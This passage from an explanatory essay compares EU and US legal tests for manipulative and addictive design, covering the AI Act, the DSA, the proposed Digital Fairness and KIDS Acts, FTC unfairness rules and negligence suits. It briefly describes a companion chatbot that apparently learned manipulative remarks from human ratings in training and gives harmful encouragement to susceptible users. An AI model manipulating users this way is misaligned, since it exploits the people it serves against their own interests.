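To enforce a duty of loyalty, a court would have to decide whether a provider had put its own interests ahead of its users'. Most existing and proposed laws use tests that outsiders can apply more easily, such as whether a design deceives people, impairs their decisions, causes serious harm or encourages compulsive use. Each of these tests resembles one of the philosophical criteria but omits part of it, so the same product can pass one test and fail another.

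### Manipulation that causes significant harm

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It prohibits an AI system if

- the system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
- these have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
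- people therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken; and
- this causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The wording leaves the role of intention unclear, since "purposefully" suggests that somebody must mean to manipulate, while "or the effect" suggests that results are enough. In its 2025 guidelines on the ban, the European Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, for instance because they earn good ratings from people during training. So the provider of the companion chatbot could not defend itself merely by showing that no employee wrote the sad remark.

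It could more easily argue that the harm was not significant. Someone who stays up another twenty minutes has grounds for complaint, but few people would call one such evening a significant harm. But the Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time, so a year of short nights might qualify.

On Noggle's Mistake Account, the feed could manipulate the late-night viewer even though she knows all the facts. But the Act protects the ability to make an *informed* decision, and she knows how late it is. A court could decide that this ability includes being able to act on what one knows, though the wording does not require that.

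Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Unlike Article 5(1)(a), it does not require a manipulative technique, but the conditions of distorted behaviour and significant harm still apply. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, includes both provisions among the rules that bear on addictive design. Sax's list of exploitable characteristics is much longer than the one in Article 5(1)(b) and includes needs that everyone has. The preamble gives extreme poverty as an example of a social or economic situation, so a lonely man might have to persuade a court that loneliness also counts as a social situation.

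### Interfaces that deceive or manipulate

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) prohibits providers of online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban applies whether or not users are harmed. The word "free" makes this closer to a test of autonomy and gives the viewer a better argument than she has under the AI Act.

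However, Article 25 applies only to online platforms, meaning services that store their users' content and spread it to the public. This includes the short-video feed but not the meditation app. It also excludes any practice covered by the EU's data protection regulation or its 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Since the directive covers most of what companies do to influence consumers, Article 25 may apply to few practices.

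The Commission has pursued addictive design mainly through other parts of the DSA, which require the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a preliminary finding that TikTok broke the law through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its recommender system. *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), reports such findings against three very large platforms. These findings are not final, and the companies can still contest them. The DSA Observatory (2026) objects that the DSA makes platforms manage the risks of engagement-driven design without directly regulating the design. A provider might respond by adding a break reminder while still choosing every new version of its feed by watch time.

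The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would go further. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in all member states. According to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the directive dates from before the "data and attention economy". The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and either could change it.

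Article 10(1) would prohibit interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the wording closely follows the DSA's, but that the new ban would apply to every trader with an online interface. The ban would therefore cover the meditation app. Because an interface need only be "likely" to manipulate consumers, an authority would not have to find a user whom it had actually manipulated. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum similarly proposed judging practices instead of millions of individual states of mind.

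The proposal also contains a blacklist of ten practices that would always be unlawful. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions false claims that stock is low, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. To enforce the blacklist, an authority need only show that a company used a listed practice, so nobody has to define manipulation or measure its effects. This resembles Barnhill's suggestion to examine the particular features that people complain about.

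A fixed list would soon be out of date, because designers can invent new practices. The Commission could add these without sending the law back to Parliament. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this power is likely to raise a constitutional question, since only the legislature may decide the essential elements of a law. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the power and would extend it to unfair practices offline.

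The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for infringements that affect consumers across much of the EU. National authorities would handle other cases, with lower maximum fines.

### One more clip as a transactional decision

Consumer law traditionally protects decisions about transactions, such as whether to buy something or cancel a contract. Article 3(3) of the Digital Fairness Act makes clear that continuing to use a service is also a *transactional decision*. A viewer who keeps watching free clips is therefore making a decision the law protects, even though she buys nothing. According to Sibony and colleagues, this writes into law an interpretation that developed under the old directive.

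The viewer's ninety minutes would then count even if she spent no money. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, reports the Commission's estimate that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer harm, including the value of lost time.

Under the 2005 directive, whose substance the proposal keeps, a practice materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A provider's own experiments can provide evidence that a practice causes such decisions. Suppose a provider randomly assigns viewers to watch with or without autoplay, and 60% of those with it and 45% of those without it continue past a limit they set. Then at least 15 in every 100 viewers would continue past their limit with autoplay but not without it.

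The provider could still deny that it had impaired anyone's ability to make an *informed* decision. It could also point out that the directive's test is normally the effect on the average consumer, who is presumed to be reasonably well informed and observant. If autoplay makes no difference to the other 85 viewers, a court might decide that it does not distort the average consumer's behaviour. This defence would be even stronger for the provider of a chatbot that gives harmful encouragement only to a susceptible 2% of users.

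European law addresses part of this problem by letting an authority assess a practice that targets a particularly vulnerable group from that group's perspective. The 2005 directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity as causes of vulnerability. Article 5(3) of the new proposal adds any specific "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances as well as from belonging to a category. Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), complains that being vulnerable is apparently no longer enough. In this view, exhaustion, loneliness and money worries can all change how people respond to commercial pressure.

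Both readings are reasonable. A man who turns to a companion chatbot after his wife's death would probably qualify, because bereavement is a grave misfortune. The viewer probably wouldn't, because she is only tired, although a feed that has learned her habits may influence her most then.

The proposal also does less about personalised offers than it might have. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling that targets known minors or uses sensitive data, such as health data. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment also covered advertising that exploits vulnerabilities more generally, but Article 12 does not. Suppose the meditation app offers an anxious user an expensive subscription on a Sunday night. If it chose that moment from her mood notes, it may have used health data. If it used only her clicks, the position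 is less clear, even though the offer would exploit the same anxiety.

### Two definitions of addictive design

The European Parliament called for rules on addictive design in December 2023. Its resolution mentioned endless scrolling, pull-to-refresh and notifications meant to recapture people's attention (DSA Observatory, *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA*, 2026). The term "addictive design" first appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text in autumn 2026, according to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026). It is now in two proposals, the Digital Fairness Act and the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission put forward on 17 September 2026 to protect children online.

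| | KIDS Act, Article 9 | Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Minors | Consumers of any age |
| Services | Social media and video-sharing platforms | Digital services more widely |
| Test | Intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use | Designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage such use |
| Main consequence | The provider must not design or run the service this way | Users must be able to switch the feature off |

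Neither test requires a provider to want compulsive use. "Reasonably foreseen" is close to a negligence standard, because it depends on what a careful provider would have expected. "Likely" depends on the design's probable effect, regardless of what the provider could have known. The difference matters most when a new ranking model unexpectedly keeps fifteen-year-olds up at night. In the model's first week, the provider might argue that nobody could have foreseen this. That argument would be stronger under Article 17 than under Article 9, but it fails under both once the provider has seen figures showing the effect.

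The KIDS Act also gives examples, which according to Galissaire include autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that draw minors back, rewards for posting, and mechanisms that press users to return regularly or lose benefits. The obligations apply to anyone the provider has not established to be over 18, so an adult who has not proved their age would get the same protection.

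AI companions and general chatbots also have obligations under the KIDS Act. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said they could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Such a rule might require a provider to remove the sad goodbye for a 16-year-old but not for a lonely 40-year-old.

Dreyer, in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, observes that the proposal regulates how services work, with almost no rules on what they show. This is partly because the legal power to judge media content has traditionally belonged to the member states. The approach also suits the subject, since autoplay extends a session whatever the next clip is about.

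The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, criticises the definitions as vague. It argues that defining addictive features by "compulsive" or "excessive" use leaves open whether books and television are also addictive (ITIF, 2026). It adds that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission could not cite clinical evidence that these features cause addiction.

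The clinical point is accurate about diagnosis but is a weaker objection than it sounds, because consumer law does not require a victim to be ill. A healthy person can lose money to a misleading advertisement, and people in the experiment with time limits were willing to pay for help using their phones less. The worry about vagueness is stronger, because "excessive" gives no number of hours and thriller writers also intend readers to find it hard to stop. One way to make the term more exact would be to count use as excessive when it regularly exceeds limits that users set in advance. Providers could measure this, and it would exclude most thrillers.

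California and New York chose a more mechanical definition in laws passed in 2024 to protect minors. In both states, an "addictive feed" is roughly one that uses information about the viewer or their device to select or rank users' posts, with some exceptions. Anyone who can inspect the software can tell whether a feed meets this definition. But the definition would cover a personalised feed of bicycle repair guides that nobody watches for long, and it would not cover features such as streaks.

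### Who has to switch the feature off

For adults, the Digital Fairness Act mainly requires that users be able to switch off attention-maximising features. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks this leaves too much to users. The Commission considered having these features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer's experience. EDRi had asked for that default in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), and had also wanted the law to presume addictive design unfair when it removes the cues that help people stop.

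People tend to keep default settings and rarely use the time limits on their phones, which supports this criticism. An off switch would help only viewers who look for it. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to have to opt in to such features. Those respondents were already likely to favour strong rules, so the figure is weak evidence of what the public wants.

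A default of "off" has drawbacks too. Someone who likes autoplay while cooking would have to switch it on, though only once, and a provider could keep asking until people agreed. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made choices so tiresome that people blamed the privacy rules. The blacklist's ban on nagging should prevent some of this. Article 29 should also help. Sibony and colleagues explain that it would prohibit any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules, so a provider that hid the switch deep in its menus would be taking a legal risk.

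Domínguez de Olazábal also asks whether a feature could be unlawful as manipulation even when users can switch it off. *Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* argues that the 2005 directive should already prohibit interfaces that use big data and behavioural traits to make people spend more time on a service, either as undue influence or under its general test of unfairness. If that is right, and the new law keeps the substance of the old one, letting users switch the feature off should not be a complete defence. But a company would certainly argue that Article 17 is the specific rule and that it has complied with it.

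The Computer and Communications Industry Association has the opposite complaint, that the proposed Digital Fairness Act duplicates existing law despite the Commission's pledge to cut red tape (Peters, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*). There is some overlap, since a video platform with teenage users could face the DSA, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act over the same autoplay button, but there is much less for a meditation app.

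### Whether the meditation app's streak would be caught

This table gives the probable result under each European rule if the app's user is an adult, the counter resets to zero after a missed day, and a reminder at nine in the evening mentions the count she could lose.

| Rule | Does it apply to the app? | Probable effect on the streak |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Only if an AI system is involved, for example in timing the reminder | None, unless the harm is significant |
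| DSA, Article 25 | No, since the app is not an online platform | None |
| KIDS Act, Article 9 | No, since it is neither social media nor a video-sharing platform | None |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Yes | A ban on deceptive or manipulative messages about the streak, but probably not on the counter |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | Probably, because it mentions engagement streaks | A switch to turn the streak off |

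The result under the KIDS Act is odd, because a mechanism that presses people to return or lose a benefit is close to the definition of a streak. The Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines under the DSA already advise platforms to turn communication streaks off by default for minors. But neither the Act nor the guidelines would cover the same streak counter in a meditation app.

Under Article 17, the provider could argue that ten minutes of meditation a night is not excessive. "Compulsive" better describes a user who leaves a friend's party to save her 200-day streak. But streaks may help another user to meditate as she intended, and an authority assessing the whole product would find both kinds of user. An off switch seems a sensible response, because it lets the second user keep the streaks that help her.

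The switch is less useful to someone whose values have changed. If she now cares more about the number than about being calm, she will not want to turn it off, and she may resent the suggestion. None of these rules covers value capture itself. A law could require providers to hide the counter occasionally, but that would be intrusive for a product that many people use happily.

The app's subscription model doesn't settle the matter either, because the European Parliament's 2023 resolution, published on EUR-Lex, recognised that subscription services may or may not contain addictive features. The proposal's rules on subscriptions may help this user more than the rule on streaks. Stanciuc reports that companies would have to send reminders before renewals, get people's active acceptance before a free trial becomes a paid plan, and let them cancel online in a few clicks. A renewal reminder would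 let her consider whether the app is still worth £60 without a streak to save that evening.

### Unfairness, consent and negligence in the United States

American federal law has no general ban on manipulation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test combines harm with something like voluntariness. If the FTC alleged that a feed made viewers lose sleep, the provider would say that they could have closed the app, and the FTC would have to show why that was too much to expect.

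The FTC can police subscriptions more easily because a separate statute requires online sellers to disclose the terms of recurring charges, get the customer's express informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop paying. These duties match three of the conditions for valid consent: information, voluntariness and the power to withdraw. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had signed people up to Prime without their consent and made cancelling difficult. The FTC said in its complaint that Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic.

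California's privacy law applies the idea of consent more directly. It defines a dark pattern as an interface with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. An interface can meet this definition even if the designer did not intend that effect. If a company uses a dark pattern to get a user's agreement, that agreement does not count as consent. But the rule concerns consent to the use of personal data, so it cannot help someone who objects to autoplay.

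Courts have also considered feeds under ordinary negligence law. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for the addictive design of their platforms, according to a column in the Miami Herald. Plaintiffs in such cases focus on design partly because a federal statute, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A judge in California's coordinated litigation had allowed negligence claims to proceed in 2023. In such claims, the jury decides whether the company failed to take reasonable care and whether that failure was a substantial factor in causing the plaintiff's harm.

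A negligence claim does not require a theory of manipulation, and it fits Klenk's picture of a provider that does not care how it keeps people watching. It also deals with one person at a time. The small average effects of leaving Facebook or Instagram do not rule out serious harm to a particular teenager, and a jury can hear evidence about that teenager. But a plaintiff must have suffered real harm, so millions of people who each lose an hour a night have no practical way to sue.

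### A right not to be manipulated

Sunstein proposes to address manipulation directly, through a legal right not to be manipulated. He defends this right partly on grounds of welfare, arguing that people usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, so a manipulator who replaces their choice with his own will often choose worse for them. He thinks the moral right not to be manipulated holds against government officials as well as companies.

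A legal right against manipulation needs narrower limits than a moral one. The law does not punish every lie or act of cruelty, and a general ban on manipulation could reach flirtation, political speeches and much ordinary advertising. Sunstein therefore suggests starting with practices that take people's money or time without their real consent, such as hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to leave. He compares these practices to theft. A company that takes your money through a charge you never noticed is acting much like a thief who takes it by force or by lying, even if every statement on the company's website is true.

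The comparison with theft works well for the meditation app if it hides its "cancel" link, because a user who has tried to leave is still paying. The late-night viewer has lost time, and the Digital Fairness Act comes close to recognising that a company can wrongly take it, because it treats continued use as a transactional decision. But she gave up each minute knowingly, so a court would have to decide whether giving in to temptation counts as consent. The user who has come to love her streak is the hardest to describe as a victim of theft, because she does not think she has lost anything.
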